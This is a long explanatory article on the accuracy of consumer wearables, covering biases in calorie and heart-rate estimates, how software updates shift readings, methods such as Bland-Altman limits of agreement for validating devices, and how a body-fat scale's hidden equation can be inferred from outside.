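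Body fat affected the pulse readings slightly. Among people with type III or IV skin, the average bias was close to zero for those with a BMI below 25 and a little over one beat per minute too high for those above 30. The correlation between body fat and bias was positive for every watch, though the researchers give two values for the Apple Watch (0.31 in the text and 0.42 in a table) and two for the Garmin (0.36 and 0.51). They warn that small biases can add up in calorie estimates over several hours, but the true total would grow along with the excess, so a 1 percent error would remain about 1 percent.

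The evidence on pulse is limited because the mean errors come from only 33 to 36 people per watch, and the calorie formula may use a different version of the pulse from the one the watch exports. A misread pulse may explain individual bad readings, but it cannot explain most of the average error.

Wrist movement is an even less likely cause. The researchers chose a recumbent bike partly to keep the wrists still, and told participants to hold its side handles throughout. But this may have caused a different problem, because when the wrists don't move, the accelerometer provides almost no information about effort, and the formula has to depend on the pulse and the profile. Apple lists indoor cycling among the workouts for which its calorie estimate relies most on heart rate. The same watches might do better when someone is walking, because the arm's swing gives the software more information.

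The two remaining explanations, which concern the formula and the people it was fitted to, would affect lean riders differently. Lean riders should get accurate figures if a company fitted its formula only to lean people, but figures that are too low if it fitted a weight-based formula to people of every build. The published averages can't distinguish between the two, because the average participant had a BMI of almost 30. The study's data are online, so someone could examine the leanest riders separately. Even then, both explanations could be true, as they were for the invented company.

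Kostrna and colleagues cite two earlier papers to support the idea that most companies calibrate on lean people. One of these, by Wei and colleagues, tested research algorithms but no company's own formula. Kostrna and colleagues acknowledge that the proprietary algorithms prevent "mechanistic attribution of error patterns", so they can describe the pattern but cannot identify its cause.

A new watch also lacks information about its wearer, and Apple warns that calorie errors may be higher until the watch has estimated the wearer's fitness from outdoor walks and runs. At the same pulse, a fit person uses more oxygen than an unfit person of the same weight. A watch that assumes average fitness would therefore overestimate the calories that unfit riders burn. If the riders with more body fat were also less fit, as seems likely, the error would grow with body fat even if the company's calibration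 population had been perfectly balanced.

Each participant rode only once, so Kostrna and colleagues could not see whether the watches became more accurate with use. Such improvement might explain part of the difference between their result and Apple's. Apple reports an average error of −2 percent for the group of workouts that includes indoor cycling. In the Miami study, Apple's watch read about 22 calories too high on a session of about 90. Apple may also have tested leaner people, longer rides without rest periods, or different software.

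The last explanation in the table is a possible mismatch in how resting energy was counted. Kostrna and colleagues describe their subject as the energy of physical activity, but they recorded each watch's total for the session and do not explain how they treated resting energy on either side of the comparison. By the convention of one calorie per kilogram per hour, a person resting for 20 minutes uses 20 calories at 60 kg and 37 at 110 kg. If one side included these calories and the other did not, the error would grow with the rider's weight. This could account for much of the Apple Watch's 22 calories, but not for all of the Garmin's 69.

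Access to the software would settle much of this quickly. The researchers could rerun the calorie formula with the chest strap's pulse readings instead of the watch's. If the error stayed the same, the watch's pulse readings were not the cause. They could then enter each rider's measured fitness into the formula, and next compare riders of the same weight but with different amounts of body fat. Only the makeup of the calibration population would remain unknown, and a company could describe that in a paragraph.

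### Body fat from another black box

Kostrna and colleagues had to rely on a second consumer device, the Omron HBF-306C hand-held impedance meter, to measure body fat, one of their main variables. They also took skinfold measurements with callipers but preferred the meter for the main analysis because its results depend less on the user's skill.

The researchers name the meter but do not give its prediction equation, so readers can't tell how much of each body-fat figure came from the electrical reading and how much from the person's height, weight, age and sex. The watches use the same four profile entries, so if the meter's equation depends heavily on weight, a finding that calorie errors rise with "body fat" may partly mean that they rise with weight. Random errors in the meter would instead make a real relationship look weaker than it is.

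The skinfold measurements are a partial check because they come from a different method. Sex is harder to rule out as an explanation, because the main statistical model included the watch, body fat and skin type but not sex. Women have more body fat than men on average, so a formula that gives values that are too high for women would produce some of the same pattern.

The order of recruitment may also have mixed the effect of body fat with that of software updates. The study ran from January 2023 to September 2025. Most of the early volunteers had a BMI below 30, so once the researchers had 33 such people, they accepted only those with a BMI of 30 or more. The heavier participants therefore tended to ride later, perhaps with newer software on the watches. In the heart-rate study, the researchers acknowledge that the software may have changed during data collection. Updates from four companies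 are unlikely to have all made the calorie error worse, so they probably explain little of the body-fat effect. But for any single brand, nobody outside the company can rule out that an update contributed to it.

### One watch, two downloads

JP Onnela, a biostatistician at Harvard, has described an unusually direct test of how software changes might affect health data. The account appears on the website of Beiwe, an open-source platform that Onnela developed for research with phones and wearables. The data came from Hassan Dawood, a research fellow at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, whose Apple Watch had been recording heart rate variability (HRV) since December 2018. Dawood exported the data on 5 September 2020 and again on 15 April 2021. Both files covered the same 640 days, only 18 of which had no data.

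The two files should have been identical, since nothing about those days could have changed. The average HRV was similar, at 52 ms in the first file and 55 ms in the second. But the variance fell from 1,240 to 572, which means the standard deviation fell from about 35 ms to 24 ms. The correlation between the files was only 0.67. These figures imply that the two values for the same day typically differed by about 26 ms, or half the average reading.

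Onnela saw this as a company's algorithm changing over time, and concluded that reproducible research needs raw data. But when The Verge reported the comparison in July 2021, Apple said that it does not apply new algorithms to past data, according to AppleInsider's *Apple Watch 'black box' algorithms unreliable for medical research*. Apple could not explain the discrepancy but suggested that third-party export apps might cause such problems. Dawood had used one, Health Auto Export.

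Apple's suggestion is worth taking seriously, because Onnela compared daily averages and an app has to decide how to calculate them. Suppose a watch takes several readings a day, which vary independently with a variance of 1,240. An app at first exports one reading for each day, then, after an update, exports the average of that reading and one other. The overall average stays the same, the variance falls by half to 620, and the correlation between the old and new files is 1/√2, or 0.71. These results are close to the variance of 572 and correlation of 0.67 that Onnela found, even though Apple changed nothing in this example.

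The published figures could result from a fault in the app or from a new version of Apple's software that smoothed the readings. Exporting the individual readings without a third-party app and matching them by time would distinguish the two explanations. If the times agreed but the values differed, somebody had recalculated the values. If one file simply contained more readings per day, the difference would come from the export.

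One person's data can prove that researchers cannot assume two downloads will match, but cannot show how often mismatches happen or that Apple changed anyone's past data. *Revisiting customized algorithms for research grade devices* (Walch and Chee, 2025) nevertheless states as fact that Apple changed its HRV algorithm in 2021 and that this caused the mismatch, citing only The Verge's article.

### Exercise minutes before and after an update

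Apple's reply concerns past data and does not address how much new readings change when a watch gets new software. Sturrock, Moineddin and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of software and hardware version on Apple Watch activity measurement*, measured this in 253 Apple Watch owners in Canada. A study app read the owners' stored activity data and the software version that had recorded each pulse reading. The researchers compared the seven days before and the seven days after each person's upgrade to a new version of watchOS, the watch's operating system.

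| Upgrade | Exercise minutes | Active calories |
|---|---|---|
| watchOS 5 to 6 | +1% | −1% |
| watchOS 6 to 7 | −8% | −4% |
| watchOS 7 to 8 | +13% | 0% |
| watchOS 8 to 9 | −9% | −3% |

The first row and the unchanged calories after watchOS 8 are within the range of chance. As a control, Sturrock and colleagues compared the two weeks before each upgrade, when the software did not change, and found no clear change in three of the four cases. The exception was watchOS 7, where exercise minutes had risen by 10 percent in the week before the upgrade, so some of the later fall may have been a return to normal.

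After watchOS 8, exercise minutes rose but active calories did not. If the new software had encouraged people to exercise more, their active calories should have risen too. An Apple Watch counts a minute of exercise when the wearer's movement is at least as intense as a brisk walk, with a threshold that the software adjusts to the wearer's fitness. A lower threshold could explain the result, because it would add exercise minutes without adding calories, but nobody outside Apple can confirm that the company lowered it.

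This is much stronger evidence than Onnela's comparison because it comes from many people who upgraded on different dates and did not involve a commercial export app. However, the participants were mostly well off and well educated, and two weeks is a short period. The study also had no reference method, so it shows that the versions disagree but not which was more accurate.

Changes of this size could easily be larger than the effects researchers look for. Suppose a walking programme really increases exercise by 5 percent, and participants upgrade from watchOS 7 to 8 halfway through. The watches would show an increase of almost 19 percent (1.05 × 1.13). If participants instead upgraded from watchOS 8 to 9, the watches would show a fall of more than 4 percent (1.05 × 0.91), and the researchers might abandon a programme that works.

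A randomised control group protects against much of this, because people in both groups upgrade at about the same time and the effect largely cancels out. Studies that follow one group for years lack this protection. About 95 percent of the people in the Canadian data upgraded at least once, typically within a month of a release. If everyone's exercise minutes jump in the same autumn, a researcher who has no group on the old software can't tell whether the cause was the update, a change in the weather or the end of a lockdown.

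Owners who watch their own trends have the same problem. Apple's Fitness app compares a person's last 90 days with the last 365, and Apple mentions in brackets that the estimates might change when it updates its calculations. If a person exercises for 40 minutes every day and an update 90 days ago raised the estimates by 13 percent, the app would compare 45 minutes with a yearly average of 41 and could show an upward arrow even though the person's exercise hadn't changed.

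### Finding updates that nobody announced

In 2015, *Systematic review of the validity and reliability of consumer-wearable activity trackers* warned that a tracker could install new firmware (its built-in software) whenever it synchronised, so its performance might no longer match what researchers had already confirmed or published. A later review, *Factors Affecting the Quality of Person-Generated Wearable Device Data and Associated Challenges*, adds that outsiders have difficulty knowing whether or when a company has changed an algorithm.

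Large datasets can reveal some of these changes. *Automated selection of changepoints using empirical P-values and trimming* describes a statistical method for finding dates when readings suddenly shift. In sleep data from Fitbit users, it found six such dates between July 2017 and February 2018 for light sleep and five for deep sleep, and four dates appeared in both sets. The researchers then searched online for explanations. The shift on 9 August 2017 fell within the ten days when Fitbit was releasing new firmware for its Alta HR, and a shift in July occurred while users were reporting faults in a new feature that divided the night into sleep stages.

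Matching dates are suggestive but not conclusive, and only some of the shifts had a match. The method also works only if many people's readings change at about the same time. If a company releases an update over several months, or if the update affects only a few users, the shift may not be detectable. Researchers who do find a shift still don't know what the company changed, so they can split their data at that date but can't correct for the change.

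### Freezing, announcing and comparing versions

The most direct remedy is to stop the software from changing. Walch and Chee report that Oura has added a way to freeze the firmware on devices in research studies. This would suit a trial in which the researchers hand out the rings, but it would be little use in a study like the Canadian one, where people wear their own watches. If a company calculates its scores in a phone app or on a server, freezing the ring's firmware may not freeze the score. Updates also tend to correct errors, so a study that keeps the same version for five years gets consistent data from software that the company may have replaced because it was wrong.

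Advance notice of updates is easier for a company to provide. According to Walch and Chee, Oura tells researchers about major updates months ahead. They argue that this is enough for most sleep studies, which usually follow each person for at most about three months, and often for only a week. A team could finish with its current participants before the update and start new ones after it. A ten-year study would also need a comparison of the two versions to combine its data from before and after the update.

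Brain-imaging researchers face the same problem when a hospital replaces a scanner, and some deal with it by measuring the same people on the old and new scanners. For wearables, the best comparison is to run both versions of the algorithm on the same recorded signals, as Apple did with its background heart-rate software. But this requires the raw signals and a working copy of each version, and usually only the company has both.

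Outsiders can try to imitate the comparison by having volunteers wear several devices with different software. Sleep studies are already expensive, however, and in a comment to The Verge quoted in 9to5Mac's *Researchers say Apple Watch data could be unreliable for health studies*, Olivia Walch doubted that anyone would be able to strap four Fitbits on a person, each with a different version, and compare them. The devices would also sit at different places on the arm, so some of the disagreement between them would have nothing to do with software.

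Even a good comparison may not produce a simple correction. Suppose an update raises women's exercise minutes by 20 percent and men's by 5 percent, in a study with equal numbers of women and men who started with the same minutes. The average rise is 12.5 percent. If the researchers divide everybody's new readings by 1.125, the women's figures are still about 7 percent too high and the men's are about 7 percent too low, so the corrected data show a false difference between the sexes. This could happen in practice. In the Canadian data, the fall after watchOS 9 was 11 percent in men and 5 percent in women, although the figure for women could be due to chance. If the company described its change, researchers would at least know which groups to compare.

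With raw data, researchers could avoid most of these difficulties by applying a single algorithm of their own to the whole study. Apple offers some raw data through SensorKit, which gives health researchers access to accelerometer and heart-sensor signals if Apple approves the project and the participants consent. Raw data also have drawbacks. Walch and Chee mention shorter battery life, long transfers and the constant work of maintaining open-source software, much of which stops working when the code it depends on changes.

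Buying devices made for research does not necessarily avoid the problem either. Sturrock and colleagues point out that ActiGraph, whose motion sensors many laboratories use, found a firmware fault in 2016 that had altered its measurements. Walch and Chee describe a more recent comparison in which Cepni and colleagues ran identical motion data through two implementations of the same published sleep algorithm, one in ActiGraph's software and the other open-source. The results differed, perhaps because of processing steps that ActiGraph had not fully described. ActiGraph has since published the code that turns motion into activity counts.

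The easiest remedy is for researchers to record the software version, which few older papers do. This is simple on an Apple Watch, which stores the operating system's version number with its readings. Sturrock and colleagues used these numbers to date each upgrade. But the numbers do not identify the version of the algorithm, so the researchers had to assume that minor updates, such as watchOS 5.1 to 5.2, do not change the measurements, and only Apple knows whether that is true.

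## How can researchers test a device they cannot open?

Researchers who cannot see a formula can still measure how wrong its results are, mostly without the company's help. They need to record the software version and get several other things right, some of which are hard to do well. A test of Google's Pixel Watch 3 is a useful guide to these other requirements. In *The accuracy of VO2 max, heart rate and energy expenditure measurements*, Lambe, Schumann and colleagues (2026) compared the watch's estimates of VO₂ max, pulse and calories with laboratory measurements of 34 healthy adults in Dublin.

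### Planning a validation study

Researchers need a reference method for each output, because a device's accuracy can vary between outputs. *A Smartwatch or Just a Watch*, for example, found the low-cost KC08 watch reliable for resting pulse but not for blood pressure or blood oxygen. In a Dublin study, participants ran on a treadmill that became steeper every two minutes while a breathing mask measured their oxygen use. The researchers accepted the highest value as a true maximum only if the runner showed at least two signs of full effort, such as a pulse within 10 beats per minute of the maximum expected for their age. Without this check, a runner who gave up early would have a reference value that was too low, and the researchers would wrongly attribute the error to the watch.

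Researchers must next decide whom to recruit. A study can compare only the groups it contains, so it needs enough people at both ends of every trait that might affect the error. The Dublin participants had an average age of 29 and a maximum BMI of 27. Fourteen of the 34 were at the 90th percentile for fitness, and none had type V or VI skin. Lambe and colleagues acknowledge that they could not analyse the errors by fitness or skin tone. An unfit 65-year-old can therefore learn very little from the results.

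Researchers should enter each person's measured height, weight, age and sex themselves, using the same values in every device that person wears, so that different profiles do not cause different results. The Dublin team entered the profiles and recorded that every watch ran Wear OS 5.1.

Researchers should also decide in advance which readings to discard. For two of the Dublin participants, the watch's pulse reading differed from the chest strap's by as much as 61 beats per minute. Lambe and colleagues kept these two in the main analysis and ran a second without them, in which the range of errors shrank by more than half.

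In *Validity of Galaxy Watch for Estimating Energy Expenditure During Intermittent Running*, Ferreira, Inoue and colleagues (2026) tested two Samsung models on 148 adults and removed any value that fell outside the middle half of the data by more than 1.5 times the width of that half. This rule is objective, but it can hide the failures that buyers most need to know about. Suppose half of a watch's errors lie between −20 and +20 calories. Applying the rule to these errors would delete every one larger than 80 calories in either direction, even if the watch's formula had caused it. The researchers do not report how many values they removed. Samsung funded the study, and all the authors work for an institute that carried out the project in partnership with the company.

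### Limits of agreement

Suppose one watch is off by −1, −1, 0, 1 and 1 calories for five people, and another is off by −12, −6, 0, 6 and 12. Both have a bias of zero, but the second is worse. Limits of agreement, a method developed by the statisticians Martin Bland and Douglas Altman, show the difference.

The method combines the bias, d̄, with the standard deviation, s, of the differences between device and reference. Researchers calculate s with the SDNN formula, using each person's difference in place of a heartbeat interval.

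On a bell curve, the range that holds about 95 percent of the differences has these lower and upper limits:

limits of agreement = d̄ ± 1.96 × s

The standard deviations of the two invented watches are 1 and 9.5 calories, so their limits are about ±2 and ±19.

For the Pixel Watch's estimate of VO₂ max, the bias was −0.53 and the standard deviation was 6.14, both in millilitres of oxygen per kilogram of body weight per minute. Multiplying 6.14 by 1.96 gives 12.03. The limits are therefore −0.53 − 12.03 = −12.56 and −0.53 + 12.03 = 11.50. The results for all three outputs were:

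| Output | People analysed | Bias | Standard deviation | Limits of agreement | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VO₂ max (mL/kg/min) | 26 | −0.53 | 6.14 | −12.56 to 11.50 | 8.7% |
| Pulse (beats per minute) | 33 | −2.39 | 11.24 | −24.42 to 19.65 | 2.7% |
| Calories in the treadmill test | 30 | −8.43 | 32.81 | −72.75 to 55.88 | 15.0% |

The watch could show anything from about 27 to 52 for a person with a true VO₂ max of 40. In the invented population whose average VO₂ max fell by 0.4 a year, an error of 12 would make someone seem 30 years older or younger. The watch put only eight of the 26 people in the correct fitness band. It was one band off for 14 and at least two bands off for four.

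The same estimates may still be useful for averages. The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so it is typically about 1.2 for 26 people (6.14/√26) and would be about 0.12 for 2,600. But averaging reduces only random error. If a watch reads 5 too low for unfit people, the average for a million unfit people will also be 5 too low.

The limits are estimates, with a standard error of roughly √3 × s/√n, or about 2.1 in this study. The paper puts the true lower limit somewhere between −16.85 and −8.27. For a subgroup of only four people with the same spread of errors, the limits would be uncertain by about 17 in either direction, which would make them useless. A team therefore can't make up for a narrow sample by dividing it into groups afterwards.

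Using a single pair of limits also means assuming that errors are about the same size for everyone. The watch's estimates had a standard deviation of 10.2 across participants, compared with 7.0 for the laboratory values. The watch therefore exaggerated the differences between people, and its errors may depend on how fit the wearer is.

Lambe and colleagues describe the watch's limits of agreement as comparable to those of conventional exercise tests that estimate VO₂ max without pushing people to exhaustion. But they put the limits of those tests at about ±7, much narrower than the watch's ±12. Their discussion also gives slightly different limits for the watch (−12.11 to 11.66), but only the limits in the table match the reported bias and standard deviation.

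In the Samsung study, the average difference was only about 2 calories in a session of about 214, but the limits extended 64 calories on either side of it. Ferreira and colleagues report no statistically significant difference between the watches and the laboratory. That test compares only averages, so a watch could show no significant difference while giving most people a poor estimate.

### The number on the screen or the data beneath it

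A fair comparison requires the device and the reference to measure the same thing, which is hard to arrange when the company does not say exactly what its device measures. In December 2025, two WHOOP employees and a research team led from Ohio State University exchanged letters about this problem. The team had compared resting pulse and HRV from several wearables with a chest strap's readings, over 536 nights of data from 13 adults. For the WHOOP 4.0, they used the chest strap's average over the whole night as the reference.

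Grosicki and Presby (2025), in *Accurate comparison of wearables requires contextual equivalence*, objected on WHOOP's side that the device gives more weight to the last period of deep sleep. "Contextual equivalence" means that the device and the reference use the same formula, the same hours and the same kind of average. The Ohio State team had matched the hours for a Polar watch but not for WHOOP. This could matter for the sleeper described earlier, whose RMSSD averaged 50 ms over the night and 56 ms in the sixth hour. If a device correctly reported 56 ms for that hour, its reading would appear 12 percent too high when compared with the whole-night average.

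Grosicki and Presby want companies to give researchers access to time-matched data. WHOOP had already done this for Miller, Sargent and Roach, who studied 53 adults for one night each in *A Validation of Six Wearable Devices for Estimating Sleep* (2022). WHOOP's data for every 30 seconds agreed with an ECG at 0.99 for both pulse and HRV, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

Dial, Hollander and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual equivalence for accurate comparison of wearables requires transparency*, replied that they deliberately test what a paying customer sees. Accurate beat intervals do not prove that the HRV in the app is accurate, because the company processes the intervals before displaying a result. They had also found that WHOOP describes its method inconsistently, as a measurement during the deepest period of sleep on one page and as a weighted average over the entire night on another.

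Dial and colleagues had tried WHOOP's approach in earlier in-house tests. They isolated the last period of deep sleep, as labelled by WHOOP, and calculated HRV from the reference data for that period. The result was considerably further from WHOOP's figure than the all-night average was, so the published comparison may have favoured WHOOP. They also question whether weighting by sleep stage is wise, since a review they cite found that WHOOP identified the stages correctly only 62 percent of the time. *Wrist-Based Photoplethysmography Assessment of Heart Rate and Heart Rate Variability* supports this concern and reports that misidentified deep sleep affected the precision of HRV readings from an older WHOOP model.

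Despite the dispute, the WHOOP did well. Its HRV had a bias of −0.78 ms with a standard deviation of 5.98 ms, which implies limits of agreement of roughly −12.5 to 10.9 ms. Its resting pulse was 1.4 beats per minute below the all-night average. The pulse tends to be slower in deep sleep than in dreaming sleep, so this small error may be partly due to the mismatch WHOOP complained about. Dial and colleagues say the differences fall within normal day-to-day variation. For HRV this is debatable, because the mean percentage error was 8.2 percent and daily variation was about 5.5 percent in one of the studies they cite.

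The Ohio State test shows buyers how good the displayed number is, but engineers need the underlying data to find out why it is wrong. WHOOP's principle is sound, but only researchers the company chooses to help can use its unpublished data. WHOOP could resolve much of the disagreement by publishing which minutes count towards each night's figure and how heavily each is weighted. Any laboratory could then run both tests.

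### Repeated readings

Researchers can also learn about a device without a reference method, most simply by measuring the same thing twice. Kooiman, Dontje and colleagues (2015), in *Reliability and validity of ten consumer activity trackers*, had 33 volunteers walk on a treadmill for 30 minutes at 4.8 km/h on two occasions while wearing ten trackers. Maganja, Clarke and colleagues (2020), in *Formative Evaluation of Consumer-Grade Activity Monitors Worn by Older Adults*, used two walks of 100 steps, so they could also compare the devices' counts with the correct number.

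If each reading has an independent random error with standard deviation e, the difference between two readings has a variance of 2e², so dividing the standard deviation of the differences by √2 gives e. For example, if the differences between paired step counts have a standard deviation of 70 steps, each count has a typical random error of about 50 steps. A change in one person's count would have to exceed about 137 steps (1.96 × 70) before random error became an unlikely explanation.

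This test can't detect an error that is the same every time. A scale that always displayed 25 percent body fat would be perfectly repeatable. A formula that relies heavily on the owner's profile will also be somewhat repeatable, because height, age and sex do not change between two weighings. Conversely, two readings may differ because the person has changed, for example by tiring on the second walk.

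### Several devices on one person

If two devices on one person disagree, at least one of them is wrong. With three devices, researchers can estimate the random error of each, provided the errors are independent. Let a, b and c be the standard deviations of the errors of devices A, B and C. The variance of the difference between A and B is then a² + b², and the same applies to the other pairs. Solving for a gives:

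a² = [Var(A − B) + Var(A − C) − Var(B − C)] / 2

If the three variances are 1,300, 2,000 and 2,500, a² is 400, so A has a typical random error of 20 calories. The same method gives 30 for B and 40 for C. But subtracting one reading from another cancels any error the devices share. If all three watches overestimate a rider by 60 calories because their makers used weight instead of fat-free mass, comparing their readings will not reveal the error.

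Adding trusted devices makes the comparison more informative. *The Apple Watch spO2 sensor and outliers in healthy users* (Schröder, Förster and colleagues, 2023) compared two watches with two medical oximeters on 38 healthy people at rest. Fourteen percent of the watch readings were below 95 percent oxygen, though none were below 92. If readings were independent, a healthy person who took three would have a 36 percent chance of getting at least one below 95. A study of healthy people can't show whether a watch would detect dangerously low oxygen. Jiang, Spies and colleagues (2023) recruited people with and without chronic lung disease for *Investigating the accuracy of blood oxygen saturation measurements in common consumer smartwatches*.

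In *Accurate measurement of simulated slow and altered walking activity*, Rowe, Weight and colleagues (2025) rotated 12 devices between the arm, waist and leg to separate the effect of position from that of the device. The 27 healthy adults wearing them walked slowly or shuffled on a treadmill. An investigator counted the true steps from video, repeating each count until two in a row matched. Across all positions, the mean percentage error was 9 percent for the Apple Watch and 80 percent for the GENEActiv, a research device. The GENEActiv does not display steps, so the team counted them from its raw data with published software. That software may have caused much of the error, so open methods also need testing.

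### Known and empty inputs

Researchers can test a tracker on a machine, which repeats a movement more exactly than a person can. *Youth Oriented Activity Trackers* describes spinning children's trackers on an orbital shaker at three speeds as a first "hurdle". The researchers reasoned that a tracker that cannot register changes in such regular movement is unlikely to work in daily life. However, a working tracker may also fail, because its software may be designed to ignore movement that doesn't look human.

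White, Finnegan and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of raw accelerometry data from ActiGraph, Apple Watch, Garmin, and Fitbit*, tested the sensors on a shaker and recorded the motion signal with apps instead of relying on the makers' step counts. They tested ten devices of each model at speeds from 0.6 to 3.2 turns per second. Devices of the same model agreed well, scoring 0.99 for Apple, 0.97 for ActiGraph and 0.88 for both Garmin and Fitbit, where 1 is perfect agreement. One ActiGraph gave impossible values, and the researchers dropped it from the accuracy analysis.

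They also report that no model's readings matched the shaker's acceleration, but the reference values seem wrong. An object moving in a circle of radius r at f turns per second has an acceleration of 4π²rf². The paper gives an orbit 1.9 cm across, so r is 0.95 cm, and 3.2 turns per second should produce about 0.39 g (g is the acceleration of gravity). The paper gives 0.125 g, which is too small by a factor of about π.

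The researchers also compared mismatched quantities. They took the total acceleration registered by each device and subtracted 1 g for gravity. On a level table, gravity pulls at right angles to the movement, so when the table accelerates at 0.39 g, a perfect sensor would give √(1² + 0.39²) − 1, or about 0.07 g. The finding that Garmin's sensor was the least accurate is therefore doubtful. The agreement between devices of the same model is unaffected because it does not depend on the reference.

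Researchers would learn little about the algorithms for calories or sleep from even a flawless shaker test, because those algorithms also need pulse data. White and colleagues add that the "raw" motion data are not completely raw, because the companies process the signal before apps can read it.

Researchers can give a device an empty input to test whether it detects that there is nothing to measure. Shen reports in *Why is Xiaomi's fitness tracker detecting a heartbeat* that users of the Chinese social network Weibo posted pictures of a Xiaomi Mi Band 3 displaying a heart rate on a roll of toilet paper, in one case 59 beats per minute. Paper reflects the sensor's light, as skin does. Futurism points out that a tracker that reports a pulse in a banana may still measure a person's pulse correctly.

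The toilet roll test proves that the band can display a believable pulse when there is none. This matters when a watch is loose or loses the signal during a run. But a few pictures do not show how often it happens. A proper study would put many bands on several objects, record the share of time each one displays a number, and repeat the test with bands worn loosely on real wrists.

### Why results expire

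Rowe and colleagues tested an Apple Watch Series 5 between August 2020 and March 2021 and published the results in October 2025. The paper's title calls the Apple Watch "best in class", but by September 2026 Apple had reached Series 12. Anyone who bought a new watch because of this study would be relying on a test of a different product.

Researchers have trouble keeping up with new devices and software. Lambe and colleagues cite an estimate that only 11 percent of consumer wearables have been validated for even one metric, and that fewer than 5 percent of all the metrics these devices report have been validated. They also warn against assuming that the Pixel Watch is as accurate as older Fitbit trackers because it uses Fitbit's algorithms, since both the sensors and the software have changed.

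A software update can also make a test result out of date without changing the product's name, but owners can easily blame an update for a change that has another cause. In R-bloggers' *Changes in Apple Health Export* (2021), a blogger blamed watchOS 7 for a sudden rise in resting heart rate after upgrading. But the rise began around December, and the blogger's heart rate was usually higher in winter, so the season may explain part of it.

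A laboratory could check for some changes cheaply by keeping one watch of each model and running the same shaker programme after every update. A different step count would suggest that the old validation no longer applies. If the count stayed the same, the update probably did not affect step counting on that programme, but it could still have changed the calorie, sleep or readiness estimates.

### Testing a score that has no reference

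To test a readiness score without a reference method, researchers have to predict what should happen if the score measures what the company says it does. For instance, it should fall after things known to strain the body. It should also correlate somewhat with how people feel, and people who follow advice based on it should do better than people who don't.

Ungaro, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) compared HRV, the main input to many of these scores, with wearers' self-reports in *Disconnection Between Self-Reported Wellbeing and Heart Rate Variability from Wearables*. For three months, 39 adults wore a WHOOP 4.0 and answered daily true-or-false questions. HRV averaged 54.5 ms when people reported drinking alcohol and 66.2 ms when they did not. It was also lower when they felt ill. But it was almost the same whether or not they felt stressed (63.5 and 63.1 ms), and slightly lower when they felt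 energised (64.1 compared with 66.9 ms).

The alcohol result suggests that the device responds to a real strain on the body. The energy result is harder to interpret because the analysis pooled days from different people. Suppose Ann's HRV is 92 ms on days when she feels energised and 90 ms on other days, while Ben's is 42 ms and 40 ms. Over 100 days each, Ann feels energised on 40 days and Ben on 90. The pooled average is 57 ms for energised days and 83 ms for the rest, even though both people have a higher HRV when they feel energised. Ungaro and colleagues acknowledge that future studies need models that account for repeated answers from the same person. PepsiCo, which owns Gatorade, employed the researchers and funded the study.

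Researchers should also compare a finished score with its own inputs, because the hidden formula adds nothing useful for predicting an outcome if one of those inputs predicts it at least as well. *Examining the Use of Consumer Wearable Devices and Digital Tools* summarizes two studies of Garmin's stress score, which the company's software derives from HRV. Rosenbach and colleagues found that heart rate alone had the strongest association with the stress people reported, and that the score did little to improve the prediction. Van der Mee and colleagues found that the score was related to positive moods but not to agitated negative ones, which are closer to what most people mean by stress.

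Feelings are an imperfect standard, since a person can feel fine while falling ill. People may also feel tired because their watch has just shown that they are, so researchers should ask participants how they feel before they see the score. *Nutritional Strategies for Recovery–Adaptation Coupling After Exercise* advises against judging readiness from any single reading. It recommends establishing a baseline for each athlete, repeating uncertain measurements, and acting only on a change that lasts or agrees with other signs, such as performance.

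The most direct test is to check whether the device's advice helps. Ungaro and colleagues describe an experiment by Morinaga and Takai with 12 highly trained runners. Those who adjusted their training to their HRV improved a great deal while training less than those on a fixed plan. But Ungaro and colleagues also cite a review by Medellín Ruiz and colleagues that found no statistically significant benefit of HRV-guided training for such athletes. Neither the experiment nor the review tested a brand's readiness score.

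A trial of a brand's readiness score could randomly assign some people to see their real score and others to see one from a random earlier day. Both groups would receive a number and the encouragement that comes with it, but only the first would receive current information about their bodies. If the first group trained better or fell ill less often, the trial would show that the score was useful, and researchers would not need to define readiness. They would still not know which inputs made the difference, or whether the benefit would last after the next update.

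## Can a hidden formula be reconstructed from outside?

A trial can show that a score is useful without revealing how the software calculates it. Some researchers and hobbyists try to work out the formula from a device's inputs and outputs. This is easiest with body-fat scales, because the owner types in several of the inputs and the equation is probably short.

### Changing one input at a time

Suppose a scale estimates fat-free mass like this:

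fat-free mass = a + b × H²/R + c × weight

H is the height the user enters, in centimetres, and R is the resistance between the feet. In this example, a woman who weighs 70 kg wants to find the constants. Her resistance is 550 ohms, but the scale doesn't show it to her. The hidden constants are the ones Tanita supplied to Kurtoğlu and colleagues for women: about 13.97 for a, 0.349 for b and 0.169 for c.

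With her true height of 165 cm, the scale calculates 43.08 kg of fat-free mass. When she changes the entry to 175 cm and steps back on, it calculates 45.23 kg, or 2.15 kg more. H², the square of the entered height, has risen by 3,400, so each unit adds 2.15/3,400, or about 0.00063 kg. Nothing else has changed, so this number is b/R. But she can't separate b from R, because 0.317/500, 0.349/550 and 0.380/600 all come to about 0.00063.

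The weight coefficient is easier to find. If she holds a 10 kg dumbbell, the scale registers 80 kg while the current still takes the same path through her legs. The scale's estimate of her fat-free mass rises by 1.69 kg, so c is 0.169.

To find b, she needs to know the resistance. Some devices report it. *Assessment of body fat percentage in Emirati females* used a Tanita analyser that prints the measured impedance, and notes that wrong profile entries affect the body-fat estimate but not the resistance. She could also replace her body with a 500-ohm resistor wired between the left and right plates, and put a sandbag on the scale for weight. The same change of height would now add 2.37 kg. Dividing by 3,400 and multiplying by 500 gives 0.349, which is b, and subtracting the two known terms from any reading leaves a. Laboratories already use such resistors for calibration. *Prediction and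 discrimination of skeletal muscle function by bioelectrical impedance vector analysis* checked its analyser every day with a 500-ohm resistor from the manufacturer, and the reading had to be within 1 percent.

Using a resistance reading from another device is riskier. In *Assessment of bioelectrical impedance analysis devices for data reliability*, researchers connected two device models to the same artificial circuits, and the limb readings differed by as much as 20 percent. If the second device read 660 ohms instead of 550, her estimate of b would also be 20 percent too high.

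Rounding limits the precision. If the display rounds body fat to the nearest 0.1 percent, each of her readings could be off by up to 0.035 kg and the difference between two readings by up to 0.07 kg, which is about 3 percent of the 2.15 kg. That error would have been a third of the effect if she had changed the height by only 1 cm, but less than 1 percent if she had changed it from 150 to 190 cm. Extreme entries can push the result beyond the range the scale displays, though. If the scale never displays less than 5 percent fat, every result below that looks the same.

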